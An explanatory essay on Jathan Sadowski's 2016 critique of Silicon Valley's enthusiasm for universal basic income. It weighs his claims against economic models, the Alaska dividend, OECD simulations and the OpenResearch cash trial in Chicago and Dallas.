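# Jathan Sadowski's 2016 critique of Silicon Valley's support for universal basic income

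## What did Sadowski argue in 2016, and what was he answering?

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no test of income and no duty to work. In 2016, some wealthy people in Silicon Valley were taking up the idea. Jathan Sadowski's Guardian article *Why Silicon Valley is Embracing Universal Basic Income* argued that they were serving their own interests and that the kind of UBI they were promoting would leave poor people with less. He still wanted UBI, but alongside other programmes for the poor.

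Sadowski is now a senior lecturer at Monash University in Melbourne, where he studies the political economy of information technology, with a focus on insurance. He received his doctorate from Arizona State University in August 2016 and has since written two books on technology and capitalism.

The idea of a universal basic income is far older than Silicon Valley. MIT Technology Review's *Basic Income* (2016) dates it to the early 16th century, when Thomas More, who objected to England's execution of thieves, suggested reducing poverty by giving everyone a little money. In the 1960s the libertarian economist Milton Friedman proposed replacing existing American anti-poverty programmes with a "negative income tax", under which the government would pay people whose income fell below a set line. Martin Luther King Jr. also supported a basic income. Richard Nixon got a similar plan through the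 House of Representatives, but the Senate blocked it. In June 2016 Swiss voters rejected a national scheme of about $2,500 a month, with 23 per cent in favour.

UBI appeals to both Friedman and King, probably because the term covers more than one idea. Fouksman and Klein (2019), in *Radical transformation or technological intervention?*, separate two traditions. In the radical one, the payment is large enough to redistribute wealth and let people quit bad jobs, and people receive it in addition to public services such as schools and health care. The other treats UBI as an efficient fix for poverty that leaves the rest of the economy alone, and some of its libertarian supporters hope it will shrink the welfare state. Much of Sadowski's complaint is about which of these Silicon Valley had in mind.

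### The Oakland announcement

On 31 May 2016 Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley company that funds and coaches start-ups such as Airbnb, announced a cash experiment in Oakland, California. Its president at the time was Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI. Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Y Combinator Wants to Test a Revolutionary Economic Idea* that fewer than 100 people would get enough money to cover basic living needs for six to 12 months. The payments would continue whether or not they worked, and even if they moved to another country.

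Y Combinator wanted to use the Oakland pilot to practice choosing participants, paying them and collecting data before it began a longer study. It had hired Elizabeth Rhodes, who had a doctorate in social work and political science and had done research in the slums of Nairobi. Altman had outlined the longer study in January. Nonprofit Quarterly's *If robots eat your lunch universal basic income could make it better* quotes the original post, in which he proposed paying a group of Americans for five years and admitted that "we are far from experts on this kind of research".

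Y Combinator defined basic income as "giving people enough money to live on with no strings attached", without specifying that everyone would receive it. The company's plan for Oakland was closer to a guaranteed income, which usually means regular, unconditional cash for a chosen group, most often people on low incomes.

Y Combinator was interested in a basic income because of automation. It conceded that the policy looked "fiscally challenging today". But it reasoned that if technology took over existing jobs, it should also produce abundant resources and sharply lower the cost of living, so a basic income would be both necessary and affordable. Altman added on Twitter that people would need a cushion while they moved to the jobs of the future. He also stressed that this was not socialism, because there would be a floor and above it "people can get as rich as they want".

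Forecasts of mass job loss were common. The White House told Congress that workers who earned less than $20 an hour in 2010 had an 83 per cent chance of eventually losing their jobs to machines, and that those who earned up to $40 an hour had a 31 per cent chance. The basic-income writer Scott Santens called the report "stunning", in a passage that Goenchi Mati's *Cognitive Capitalism, Silicon Valley & Basic Income* reproduces. Such fears have a long history. In *How to deal with labour in the superstar (digital) economy?*, White recalls that Keynes predicted in 1930 that the working week would fall to fifteen hours within a century. But White writes that many academics now believed the new automation differed in kind from the old, so the failure of past predictions offered little comfort.

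In *Automation and the Future of Work*, Benanav explains how this belief led to UBI. On this view, machines are already displacing workers, and a largely automated society is close. Automation should free people, but it could be a catastrophe because most people must work to live. Only a UBI can prevent that, by separating income from work. Each step depends on the one before it, and many people doubted the early ones. Erik Brynjolfsson, who studies the digital economy at MIT, told MIT Technology Review that a basic income was a good idea for a world in which robots did most of the work, but that such a world was probably 30 to 50 years away.

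### The supporters' case

Tech investors had been talking about basic income for some time before Oakland. In *Why the Tech Elite Is Getting Behind Universal Basic Income*, a January 2015 report for Vice, Schneider (2015) quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calling it "a very interesting idea" and Altman calling it an "obvious conclusion". Albert Wenger, a New York investor, had been blogging about it since 2013. He worried that the apps his own firm funded were displacing jobs with every download, and he wanted to avoid a society split between people with and without wealth. Elon Musk was more fatalistic in 2016, saying there was a "pretty good chance" of a UBI because of automation and that he was not sure what else anyone would do.

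Some supporters made a case for UBI that did not depend on robots. Natalie Foster, a fellow at the Institute for the Future, told MIT Technology Review that people with a basic income could refuse the worst-paid jobs, and that nobody would have to overwork for fear of having no safety net. Her argument is close to the radical tradition, and it counts against the view that every UBI supporter in the Bay Area wanted cheap labour.

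Others were drawn to what people might build. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman advocated basic income, which he has called "VC for the people", to a room of virtual-currency enthusiasts near Google's headquarters. Venture capital (VC) is money that investors put into young companies knowing that many will fail. By analogy, a UBI would let anybody try a project without risking ruin. Marshall Brain, the founder of HowStuffWorks, had already written a novella on a similar theme. Its hero loses his fast-food job to software and finds a new life in a basic-income colony that a visionary start-up boss created in the Australian outback.

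Another motive was to cut government. Chris Hawkins, a 30-year-old investor who had made his money from software that automates office work, credited Brain's novella as an influence. He told Schneider that the way to pay for a basic income was to "shut down government programs as you fund redistribution". A single cheque would replace public housing, food assistance and Medicaid, the health programme for Americans on low incomes.

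### Sadowski's argument, claim by claim

This account of the article draws on three published descriptions of it: a short abstract on a University of Notre Dame website about ethics at work, a December 2016 column in Fortune, and a 2025 academic opinion paper. They agree on the article's general direction but are less clear about which points were Sadowski's own and which he was reporting, and two of the best-known lines came from other people.

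One charge is that UBI lets tech companies automate jobs away without guilt, which the Notre Dame abstract attributes to "some critics". Bélisle-Pipon (2025), in *AI, universal basic income, and power*, cites Sadowski for a related argument, that promoting UBI lets the tech elite deflect criticism and keep control of the story about technology's future, while nobody challenges their pursuit of profit. This argument concerns public pressure rather than private conscience. If people expect a cheque when the jobs go, they have less reason to ask for higher taxes on the companies, or for a say in what the companies automate. Altman's remark about getting as rich as one likes, which he offered as reassurance, fits this reading rather well.

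Sadowski also had present-day workers in mind. Lashinsky (2016), in the Fortune column *Silicon Valley's Fascination With Universal Basic Income*, reports that Sadowski saw "selfish opportunism" in the Valley's enthusiasm, and gives the example that UBI would pad the incomes of people scraping by in the sharing economy. Most people now call this gig work, meaning paid tasks that workers find through an app, usually without the status of an employee. The worry seems to be that if drivers cannot live on fares alone, a UBI would make taxpayers cover the difference instead of the company. Whether pay would fall is a separate question for economists.

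The abstract attributes the other borrowed line, "venture capital for people", to "Silicon Valley techies", and the wording is very close to Waldman's. Sadowski seems to have reported it as the supporters' positive case for UBI, in contrast to the charge about guilt. The comparison is odd in one respect, since venture capitalists take a share of the company in exchange for their money, while people who receive a UBI owe nothing in return.

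Sadowski's most concrete claim was that the version of UBI then on offer would leave the poorer classes with less. A plan like Hawkins's would take money from programmes for the poor and distribute it to everybody. Schneider had made the same point the year before, when he wrote that most of the tech investors he looked at were not proposing to fund the payouts themselves and would rather have the needy pay for them.

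Sadowski therefore wanted a UBI in tandem with other social programmes that help the poor. That puts him near the radical tradition that Fouksman and Klein describe, in which the payment is added to existing public services. His broadest objection, at the end of the abstract, is to using UBI only to make "techno-capitalism" more palatable, which he argues masks the symptoms of economic injustice and leaves the causes alone.

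Some of these claims are about motive, such as the claim that tech leaders want to deflect criticism or protect their position. Others are about effects, such as the claims that a UBI would top up bad pay, leave the poor with less or hide the causes of inequality. The two kinds need different evidence, because whether Altman was sincere doesn't determine whether his policy would help or harm the poor.

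The article, as described, offers more suspicion than proof about Silicon Valley's motives. In the passage Lashinsky quotes, Sadowski asks, "Why do the wealthy and elite support seemingly radical social programs?" He wonders whether they have become enlightened, whether this is "a mea culpa designed to make exploitation more bearable", or whether it is a stealthy way to bring in their own politics while keeping their place in society. These are fair questions, and more than one of these explanations could be true. David Grusky, who ran Stanford's centre on poverty and inequality, made a similar point to MIT Technology Review without the accusation. He said some American capitalists once supported trade unions partly because they thought unions would keep workers from turning to socialism, and he saw comparable anxieties about unrest in 2016. Such self-interest is compatible with real concern,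 and it did workers no harm in the case he describes.

Sadowski's claims about effects have a different weakness, because he wrote of "the version being promoted" when there were several. Hawkins wanted to close down Medicaid. But MIT Technology Review noted a general assumption that Social Security and the existing health-care financing would survive, and Y Combinator's announcement, as Kokalitcheva reported it, named no programme to abolish and no tax to pay for the scheme. Sadowski's criticism applies directly to Hawkins's proposal, but it could only warn against what Altman might propose, since Altman had no plan yet in 2016.

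### Morozov, Tarnoff and Rushkoff

Two other writers had attacked Silicon Valley's interest in basic income in The Guardian that year, both before the Oakland announcement. Evgeny Morozov's article appeared on 27 February, and Kate McFarland (2016) summarised it for Basic Income News, the news service of a network that promotes the policy. Morozov drew on a group of Italian economists to argue for a basic income as a support for an economy that relies increasingly on knowledge and less on material production. He held that, by the same argument, Silicon Valley was the "main enemy" of the idea rather than its greatest champion. If the companies were serious, he argued, they would make users the owners of their own data. This demand is more specific than any in the descriptions of Sadowski's article, and it concerns ownership, whereas Sadowski proposed social programmes.

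Ben Tarnoff's piece followed on 16 May under the headline "Tech billionaires got rich off us. Now they want to feed us the crumbs". As Basic Income News summarises it, Tarnoff thought the industry meant to appease the public with a basic income while a wealthy few kept the profits. His view of the industry's motives was very close to Sadowski's, but he went further in questioning the premise that technology would cause unemployment. He thought this danger was overstated, and suspected that talking it up flattered successful entrepreneurs by presenting them as people who had earned their place at the top.

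Douglas Rushkoff, a writer on digital culture, changed his mind about the policy. In *Tech Firm's Push For Universal Basic Income Is Self-Serving*, Rushkoff (2017) still thought a UBI an "obvious solution" to automation, but he was bothered by who had begun to agree with him. After a talk in which he accused Uber of draining the taxi trade, its developers admitted the damage and brought up UBI themselves. "Wouldn't that let us keep going?" one of them asked. Rushkoff's explanation was that if companies automate all the jobs, nobody will have money to buy what they sell. He also asked who would pay for a UBI, given how hard Facebook was working to avoid tax. At this point his position was much the same as Sadowski's, in favor of the policy but critical of its new supporters.

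A year later, Rushkoff had dropped the first half. In *How Silicon Valley Came to Support Universal Basic Income*, Rushkoff (2018) called UBI "hush money", because the cash would flow back to the companies and leave people as consumers with no stake in anything. He now wanted to give people assets instead, such as a 10 per cent share of a company for those who supply its labour. Sadowski's article does not go nearly that far, because it allows that a UBI could be good, which Rushkoff had come to deny.

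Sadowski's later work comes closer to Tarnoff's doubts about automation. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *The Dangerous Combination of Technology and Capitalism*, he described AI as the latest attempt at a "perpetual value machine", his term for something that would produce endless profit without any workers to pay, and called the quest quixotic. According to Forelle's (2026) review, *Jathan Sadowski, The Mechanic and the Luddite*, his second book explains why: nearly everything that automated systems promise depends on exploited human labour behind the scenes. If he is right, low pay is a more pressing problem than the end of work, and the gig workers in his 2016 article matter more to the argument than the robots.

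## Would a basic income hold down wages or leave the poor worse off?

Sadowski feared that a UBI would let gig companies keep underpaying workers because the public would make up the difference. Something like this can happen with an in-work subsidy, a public payment that goes only to people with earnings. The main American example is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). In 2017 it added 40 cents to each dollar that a low-paid parent of two earned, up to a total credit of a little over $5,500 a year, as Hoynes and Rothstein explain in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries* (2019).

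### Wages

Suppose a cleaning firm pays $10 an hour and gets just enough applicants to fill its jobs. The government then adds $4 to every $10 that a parent earns. Parents who had stayed at home because $10 an hour did not cover childcare start to apply. The firm now has more applicants than jobs, so it can offer $9 and still fill them, and a parent on $9 still takes home more than before. In effect, the firm keeps part of the subsidy. A childless cleaner takes the same pay cut but gets little or no credit to offset it.

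An unconditional payment works the other way. Someone who gets $500 a month whether or not they work can wait longer for a better offer, or give up a second job. The payment raises their reservation wage, the lowest wage at which they will accept a job. Fewer people apply at $10, so the firm has to offer more or make the job less unpleasant.

In *Is the EITC Equivalent to an NIT?*, Rothstein (2009) calculated how large these effects might be. In the simplest version of his model, employers capture σ / (σ − ρ) of a wage subsidy. Here σ is the percentage increase in labour supply when take-home pay rises by 1 per cent, and ρ is the (negative) percentage change in labour demand when the wage rises by 1 per cent. With his preferred values of σ = 0.75 and ρ = −0.3, employers would capture 0.75 / 1.05, or about 71 per cent.

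The actual Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) draws single mothers into work but discourages some married women from working, because a second wage can reduce the family's credit. Rothstein therefore used 1992 data on American women to simulate the effects of spending one extra dollar on the EITC, and compared them with the effects of spending a dollar on a negative income tax for families with children. Unlike the EITC, Friedman's negative income tax pays the most to people with no earnings.

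For each dollar they received from the EITC, women's families gained 9 cents from extra work but lost 36 cents through lower wages, which left them 73 cents better off. For each dollar from the negative income tax, they lost 16 cents because women worked less but gained 55 cents from higher wages, which left them $1.39 better off. Single women without children fared worst under the EITC, losing almost exactly as much as single mothers gained.

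These results depend heavily on how far wages move. When Rothstein held wages fixed, the ranking reversed, with the EITC raising incomes by $1.39 per dollar and the negative income tax by 38 cents. His preferred case assumes that employers want 3 per cent less labour when wages rise by 10 per cent. Some studies of immigration imply a far larger response, in which case wages would hardly change. He also left out the taxes that would pay for either programme. Still, the negative income tax moved money from employers to workers in all 27 combinations of assumptions that let wages respond. In a similar later simulation, Watson (2020) estimated the wage loss at 28 to 37 cents for each new dollar of EITC.

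The comparison is relevant to UBI because, as Hoynes and Rothstein point out, a UBI with a flat tax is equivalent in accounting terms to a negative income tax. Suppose everyone gets $6,000 and pays 20 per cent tax on earnings. A person who earns $10,000 ends up $4,000 ahead, whether the government sends $6,000 and collects $2,000 or just sends the balance. So the standard theory predicts that a UBI would raise low wages, the opposite of what Sadowski feared.

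Sadowski still has a case if the payment is small. Suppose a driver needs $2,400 a month to live on and clears $2,000 from fares. Eventually he has to find other work, and if enough drivers do the same, the company must pay more to keep the drivers it needs. A UBI of $400 a month would cover his shortfall and let him stay, but it would be too small for him to quit. For him it would work much like an in-work subsidy, even though it has no work condition. Whether pay would fall depends on how many drivers are in his position and how many would use the money to drive less.

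In *Mechanics of replacing benefit systems with a basic income*, Browne and Immervoll (2018), economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), accept that employers might try to cut pay once every worker has another income. They expect this to be hard if taxes rise to match the payments, since workers as a group would then have little or no extra money for employers to take. They add that minimum wages and collective bargaining can protect the low-paid. However, gig workers often have neither because they do not count as employees.

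Alaska has the closest real case of a universal payment too small to live on. Since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from a fund it built with oil money. The dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted average of states, such as Utah and Wyoming, that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people in work, with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 per cent.

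Jones and Marinescu attribute the steady employment to Alaskans spending the money locally. Lottery studies suggest that payments of this value should reduce employment by about 1.7 percentage points, while the extra spending should add back about one point by creating jobs in places such as shops. The rise in part-time work is harder to interpret. Full-time workers may have cut their hours, as UBI's defenders would hope. But Jones and Marinescu could not rule out that people from outside the workforce took part-time jobs, some of which may have been bearable only with the dividend, as Sadowski would fear.

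The effect on pay would help to separate the two explanations, but the Alaska researchers could not measure it reliably. No combination of other states had closely matched Alaska's hourly earnings in the years before 1982, so they put little trust in their earnings results. Neither they nor Rothstein looked at app-based work. OpenResearch, which ran the study that grew out of Y Combinator's plans, later measured its recipients' work and wages, but the recipients were too few and too scattered to change what employers offer everybody else.

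Defenders of UBI would reply to Sadowski that it gives workers more bargaining power, not less. The philosopher Karl Widerquist says a basic income gives people "the power to say no", because someone who can live without a particular employer does not have to accept that employer's terms. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs and his co-author Yannick Vanderborght also stress freedom. As Hoynes and Rothstein describe their view, people with a UBI would leave unpleasant or precarious jobs for work that teaches them something or suits them better, even at low pay. If so, wages might rise for cleaning offices and fall in the arts, and a low wage would no longer reliably show that a worker had no choice.

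This reply is convincing for a payment that covers rent and food. But Van Parijs would also call a much smaller sum a basic income, and that would give workers little power to refuse work. Alaska's dividend averages roughly $125 a month, which may give a worker a little more time to look for a job but will not let many people quit one. Sadowski's worry about wages is therefore reasonable for a small UBI and much less so for one that people can live on, though the evidence for both conclusions is mostly theory and simulation.

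### The poor

Whether a UBI would leave poor people with less depends mainly on who pays for it. In a hypothetical group of ten people, two are poor and each receive $9,000 a year in targeted benefits. If the government abolishes those benefits and shares the $18,000 equally, everyone gets $1,800. The two poor people are each $7,200 worse off, and the other eight are each $1,800 better off. Sadowski essentially objected to this kind of regressive transfer, which moves money from the poor to the better-off.

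If the benefits instead stay in place, a 12 per cent flat tax on earnings can fund a $6,000 payment to everyone. The two poor people earn $10,000 each and the other eight earn $60,000 each, so total earnings are $500,000 and the tax raises the $60,000 required. Each poor person pays $1,200 in tax and gains $4,800 overall, while each of the others pays $7,200 and loses $1,200 overall.

The gross cost of this second plan is $60,000, but most of that money goes back to the people who paid it. The net cost, which is the amount transferred between people after subtracting each person's extra tax from their payment, is $9,600. Eight people each lose $1,200, and two people each gain $4,800.

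The net cost of a basic income can be far lower than the gross cost, which critics usually quote. Paying every American adult $10,000 would cost about $2.5 trillion a year before any offsets, according to *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* (2019). Hoynes and Rothstein put the gross cost of $12,000 per adult at about $3 trillion, or three-quarters of all federal spending in 2017. In *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom*, Widerquist and Arndt (2023) modelled a UBI of £8,040 a year for adults and £4,020 for children, roughly enough to reach the poverty line. They estimated a net cost of about £45 billion a year, or 2 per cent of GDP, and found that 54 per cent of families would gain.

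Net cost better shows who ends up richer or poorer, but gross cost still matters because it determines tax rates. In the ten-person example, even the two poor people lose an extra 12 cents of every additional dollar they earn. In Widerquist and Arndt's scheme, people who gain overall face a marginal tax rate of 50 per cent. *Tax and Benefit Policies to Reduce Poverty in the Netherlands* reports that a budget-neutral UBI at the level of the Dutch state pension cuts poverty by 60 per cent but requires very high income tax rates.

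Many real proposals would combine the two plans, raising taxes and cutting benefits. If the ten people abolish the old benefits and adopt the $6,000 UBI, each poor person loses $9,000 and gains $4,800, ending up $4,200 worse off. To leave the poor no worse off, the group would need a UBI of $11,250 and a flat tax of 22.5 per cent, ignoring the $18,000 that the government saves, which could reduce the tax. *Universal Basic Income Programs* (2021) reports the same pattern in simulations for Brazil, Chile, India, Russia and South Africa, where replacing existing transfers and subsidies with a UBI increases poverty unless spending rises substantially.

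The best-known simulation of such a swap covers four European countries. The OECD (2017) published it as a policy brief, and Browne and Immervoll described it in more detail. They replaced most benefits for people below retirement age with a UBI, abolished tax-free allowances and taxed the UBI itself. They kept housing benefit and any extra money for disabled people. They then set the UBI at the level each country could fund without borrowing more.

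| Country | Monthly UBI per adult, after tax | Monthly poverty line, single person | People who fall into poverty | People who leave poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | €527 | €1,074 | 3% | 2% |
| France | €456 | €909 | 5% | 2% |
| Italy | €158 | €737 | 4% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | £230 | £702 | 7% | 2% |

In Britain, poverty would rise from about 10 to 15 per cent of people in working-age households. Lone parents on low incomes would lose because a flat payment does not include the extra help they get now, while many middle-income households that had received no benefits would gain. Some of the very poorest families would also gain, because they had not been claiming the benefits they were entitled to. Inequality among people in working-age households would fall slightly.

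Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, cautioned after the brief appeared that the outcome would depend on the model of basic income and on what else changed in the benefit system. British research supports this. Johnson, Stark and Pickett (2022) simulated three schemes for the UK and found that even the cheapest, which was fiscally neutral, would reduce child poverty. This result is not directly comparable with the OECD's, which measured poverty among working-age households, but a balanced budget clearly does not determine whether the poor gain or lose.

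Hoynes and Rothstein considered two ways to pay for a UBI in the United States. If the government scrapped current income support and spent the money on a UBI, the main effect would be a "massive" shift of support from the elderly and disabled towards people with higher earnings. Households with a member over 65 received an average of $17,400 a year from Social Security, plus health cover worth $12,900. Some poor people, such as childless adults without earnings, would gain because they get very little now. If the government instead kept existing programmes and added a generous UBI funded by a progressive tax, a great deal of money would move towards the poor.

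Sadowski's claim therefore holds for a UBI funded with money from programmes for the poor, as Hawkins's would have been. It does not hold for UBI in general. If better-off people pay, it also does not hold for the version Sadowski wanted, which would keep those programmes. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed taxes only later.

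## What did the cash pilots funded by Altman and other tech donors find?

The project that Altman began in Oakland led to a trial in which 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked a little less than people who received $50 a month, and they spent more. They did not find better jobs or start noticeably more businesses, and their early gains in well-being faded after the first year. These results are disappointing for tech investors who expected cash to lead many more people to start businesses. The trial tests Sadowski's warnings less well, because neither benefit cuts nor a new tax funded the payments and most recipients kept their existing benefits.

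### From Oakland to Chicago and Dallas

Altman explained in *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (2016) that the larger study was meant to examine people's happiness, well-being, financial health and use of time. Rhodes hoped to launch it within a year of the Oakland pilot, according to slides for one of her talks posted by SCAG (2024), an association of local governments in Southern California. The first $1,000 payments went out in November 2020.

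The Oakland pilot produced little evidence. Fewer than ten people took part instead of the planned 100 or so, according to *After delay, Y Combinator Research presses on with basic income study* (2018) from BIEN, the network that runs Basic Income News. Futurism's *Y Combinator's Basic Income Experiment Is off to a Slow Start* puts the number at a few dozen, each receiving $1,500 to $2,000 a month. Either group would be too small to show the effects of the cash.

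The welfare system was the main obstacle. Food stamps and Medicaid have income limits, so a gift of $1,000 a month can disqualify a poor family from help it already gets. Some of the researchers therefore worked with Illinois legislators on a law that let recipients keep these benefits, according to *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). Texas fully protected only Medicaid and energy assistance. The non-profits that made the payments also excluded households with federal disability benefits and most people in subsidised housing, because these groups could have lost too much in benefits.

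The study was therefore closer to the UBI Sadowski wanted, which would add cash to existing programmes, than to Hawkins's plan to close them. But the study left out many of the disabled people a plan like Hawkins's would hurt most.

Y Combinator's research arm took the name OpenResearch in 2020 and is now independent of the company. In 2017 it expected the study to cost $60 million, with three-quarters, or $45 million, going to participants, according to Futurism. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food, rent* also gives $45 million as the total paid out. The monthly payments during the trial add up to $39.6 million. Earlier $50 payments and fees for answering surveys may account for much of the difference.

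It is less clear who paid. The Decoder lists $14 million from Altman, $15 million from the Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey and $6.5 million from Sid Sijbrandij, who co-founded the software company GitLab. These figures may be unreliable, since the same article wrongly says that all 3,000 participants got $1,000 a month. If they are right, Dorsey gave slightly more than Altman to the study most people call Altman's, and other funders covered at least $9.5 million. Vivalt and colleagues thank the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, and "private donors", but give no amounts.

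### How the trial worked

The non-profits recruited mostly by post, offering "$50 or more" a month to people in 19 counties in and around Chicago and Dallas. Applicants had to be between 21 and 40, with a household income of no more than three times the federal poverty line. The 3,000 people who joined had an average household income of about $29,900 a year.

At first, every participant received $50 a month. The researchers then randomly chose 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month, while the other 2,000 stayed on $50 as the control group. Anyone who lost interest early could drop out before this assignment. Payments ran until October 2023 and continued even if a person stopped answering questions. The last main survey, about 30 months in, had a 96 per cent response rate.

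### Work and pay

In 2016 Altman asked, "Do people sit around and play video games, or do they create new things?" (quoted in Ludden's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid*, a 2024 report for the American broadcaster NPR). Most recipients did neither. In the September 2025 revision of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the payments reduced the share of recipients in work by 3.9 percentage points and their working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount.

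Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,800 a year lower than it would otherwise have been. Incomes rose in both the recipient and control groups during the study, but more slowly among recipients. Because recipients got $11,400 a year more in cash than the control group, they were still about $9,600 a year better off.

The abstract of the first version of OpenResearch's *NBER Working Paper*, from July 2024, gives smaller effects: a fall of 2.0 percentage points in participation and $1,500 a year in income. The larger effects in the revised paper probably come from payroll records that employers file with the state. These records show a drop of 6.6 points among the people whom the researchers could match, while surveys alone still give 2.2 points and $1,500. The new headline figure combines the records with survey answers from people who did not agree to share their payroll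 records.

Vivalt and colleagues suggest that recipients may have understated how much they cut back on work, because the payments seem to have made them value work more and think less of people who do not work. The records omit most gig and contract work, but the surveys show no shift towards it. Even the combined estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way.

The extra time went mainly to leisure. One single father told the researchers that he had asked his boss at a restaurant for fewer hours so that he could be with his four-year-old son, but parents in the study overall did not spend measurably more time on childcare. The fall in income was larger among people without children, and larger in Texas than in Illinois, although the researchers had not planned either comparison.

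Vivalt and colleagues found little sign that the cash helped recipients hold out for better work, which UBI's defenders hope it will do. Among people with jobs, recipients earned 11 cents an hour less than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers could rule out a gain of more than 60 cents on an average wage of about $17, whereas economists they polled beforehand typically expected a rise of about $1. They also found no improvement in schedules, training or treatment by supervisors.

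Recipients seem to have felt less pressure to take the next job. They used this "power to say no" to take time off, but it did not bring them higher pay. They were more likely to look for work but sent fewer applications, and their average spell without a job lasted 8.6 months instead of 7.8. The lowest pay they would accept did not rise, at least among the thousand or so job-seekers who answered that question.

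The study did not properly test Sadowski's worry about gig work. Only 9 per cent of workers in the control group had any gig jobs, a category that ranged from driving for Uber to filling in online surveys. Gig work on the side brought in an average of about $400 a year. The cash made no clear difference to either figure, but a study with so few gig workers could easily miss an effect on them.

### Spending, well-being and politics

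Recipients reported spending $306 a month more than the control group. The largest part, $133, went on everyday goods and services such as food, clothes and phone bills. The true increase was probably higher, since people tend to under-report spending and recipients saved very little. The researchers' best estimate is that recipients' net worth ended up about $1,000 lower than the control group's, though they could not rule out a gain of up to $5,000. Rhodes told Ludden that some recipients who had been sharing homes used the money to move out on their own.

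In the first year, recipients were more satisfied with their lives, less stressed and better able to afford food. These gains had largely disappeared by the second year. The researchers are not sure why, but Rhodes pointed out that extra money can bring extra bills, as when people bought cars that then broke down. Physical health did not improve, even in blood tests. A one-year pilot would have recorded the early gains but not their fading, which is a reason to be careful with the results of the many pilots that lasted about a year.

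OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* lists the paper on children as published in July 2025. Parents spent more on their children but also reported more stress and developmental difficulties in them. Vivalt and colleagues, who summarise the results, think parents may simply have been watching more closely. The children did not do substantially better at school.

A December 2024 paper reports that the cash had no effect on recipients' political preferences or participation. Some suspect that tech leaders want a UBI to keep the public quiet, and this result is slight evidence that it would not have that effect. But the recipients got a gift from a local non-profit, and people might react differently to a government payment that tech companies had promoted as compensation for lost jobs.

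### Venture capital for the people

The trial was a more direct test of Waldman's idea that a basic income is "VC for the people". Recipients were more willing to take financial risks, and the share with an idea for a business was three percentage points higher than the control group's 58 per cent. But about 30 per cent of each group had ever started a business or helped to start one. Vivalt and colleagues could not exclude an increase of up to 2.6 points, and the effect seemed to grow over time. The businesses were small. Some people printed T-shirts, and others bought a vending machine for their apartment block.

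The 2024 results looked somewhat better for one group. Ludden reported that in the third year some participants, mostly Black, took steps to start a business. The cash may have had a real effect that took time to appear, since a lack of capital could well have held these people back. The result may also be due to chance, since comparing many groups makes an apparent success more likely. The business comparisons that Vivalt and colleagues planned in advance were by age and education, and those results were unclear.

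Monthly payments may also be a poor way to fund a start-up. Venture capitalists usually invest a large sum at once, whereas most recipients spent their $1,000 as it came. Evidence from Kenya fits this explanation. GiveDirectly, a charity whose backers include the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic firm, pays every adult in some villages about $22 a month, in some cases for 12 years. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that villagers worked as much as before but moved from wage work into self-employment. One-off lump sums had effects on business that were similar to those of the long-term monthly payments, and often larger. Two years of monthly payments had smaller effects. But a few hundred dollars covers much more of the cost of starting a business in rural Kenya than in Dallas.

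### Other American pilots

Tech money also supported an earlier and more encouraging pilot in Stockton, California. The Economic Security Project, which Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes helped set up, funded payments of $500 a month to 131 residents for two years from February 2019. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) calculate in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* that the pilot raised employment by about seven percentage points relative to a control group of 200. But with groups that small, chance alone could produce a ten-point difference.

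Stockton's mayor at the time, Michael Tubbs, later founded Mayors for a Guaranteed Income, a network that has helped dozens of cities run similar pilots. Dorsey gave it $18 million in 2020. Many cities also used federal pandemic money.

Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 122 such pilots between 2017 and 2025. Together these paid about $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 30 were randomised trials with published results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points, but individual results ranged from a 19-point fall to a 20-point rise.

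Small trials can be expected to produce such a wide range of results. Half of the 30 had 151 recipients or fewer, and the drop-out rate averaged 37 per cent in the trials where Corinth and Mayhew could work it out. A simple average also gives a trial with 100 recipients as much weight as one with 3,000. In the four largest trials, which had more than half of all recipients, the average effect was a fall of 3.2 points.

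| Pilot | People who got the full payment | Control group | Change in share of people in work (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockton | 131 | 200 | +7 |
| Compton, California | 695 | 1,402 | −5 |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 | 2,000 | −4.1 |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | 730 | +0.2 |
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | 4,992 | −4 |

The OpenResearch figure here is slightly larger than the 3.9 points in the September 2025 paper. The Los Angeles trial was large, but its results are less reliable because it lost 55 per cent of its original sample. The OpenResearch result deserves the most weight because few participants dropped out and the researchers could check participants' answers against payroll records. It suggests that cash on this scale modestly reduces work, and the small pilots are too imprecise to refute that.

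### Two readings of the results

Sceptics think the programme cost a great deal and left recipients with no better prospects. For every dollar of cash, the household's other income was about 29 cents lower than it would have been without the payments. Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, told Ludden that a permanent basic income might worsen a long decline in employment among some groups. He would rather top up wages. If someone lost a $40,000 job to automation and could only find one that paid $25,000, the government might add $15,000, but only if the person took the job. Rothstein's model suggests that employers might keep part of this in-work subsidy by paying less.

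Supporters reply that critics have misread a modest fall in work as a failure. They say the money was meant to give people choices, and some chose to rest, see their children or wait for another job. Vivalt and colleagues themselves write that recipients showed through their choices how much they value time away from work. Karina Dotson, a research manager at OpenResearch, told Ludden that the cash gave people more control over their working lives during the pandemic. One woman took a pay cut for a job with better prospects and later earned nearly six figures, though such cases were rare.

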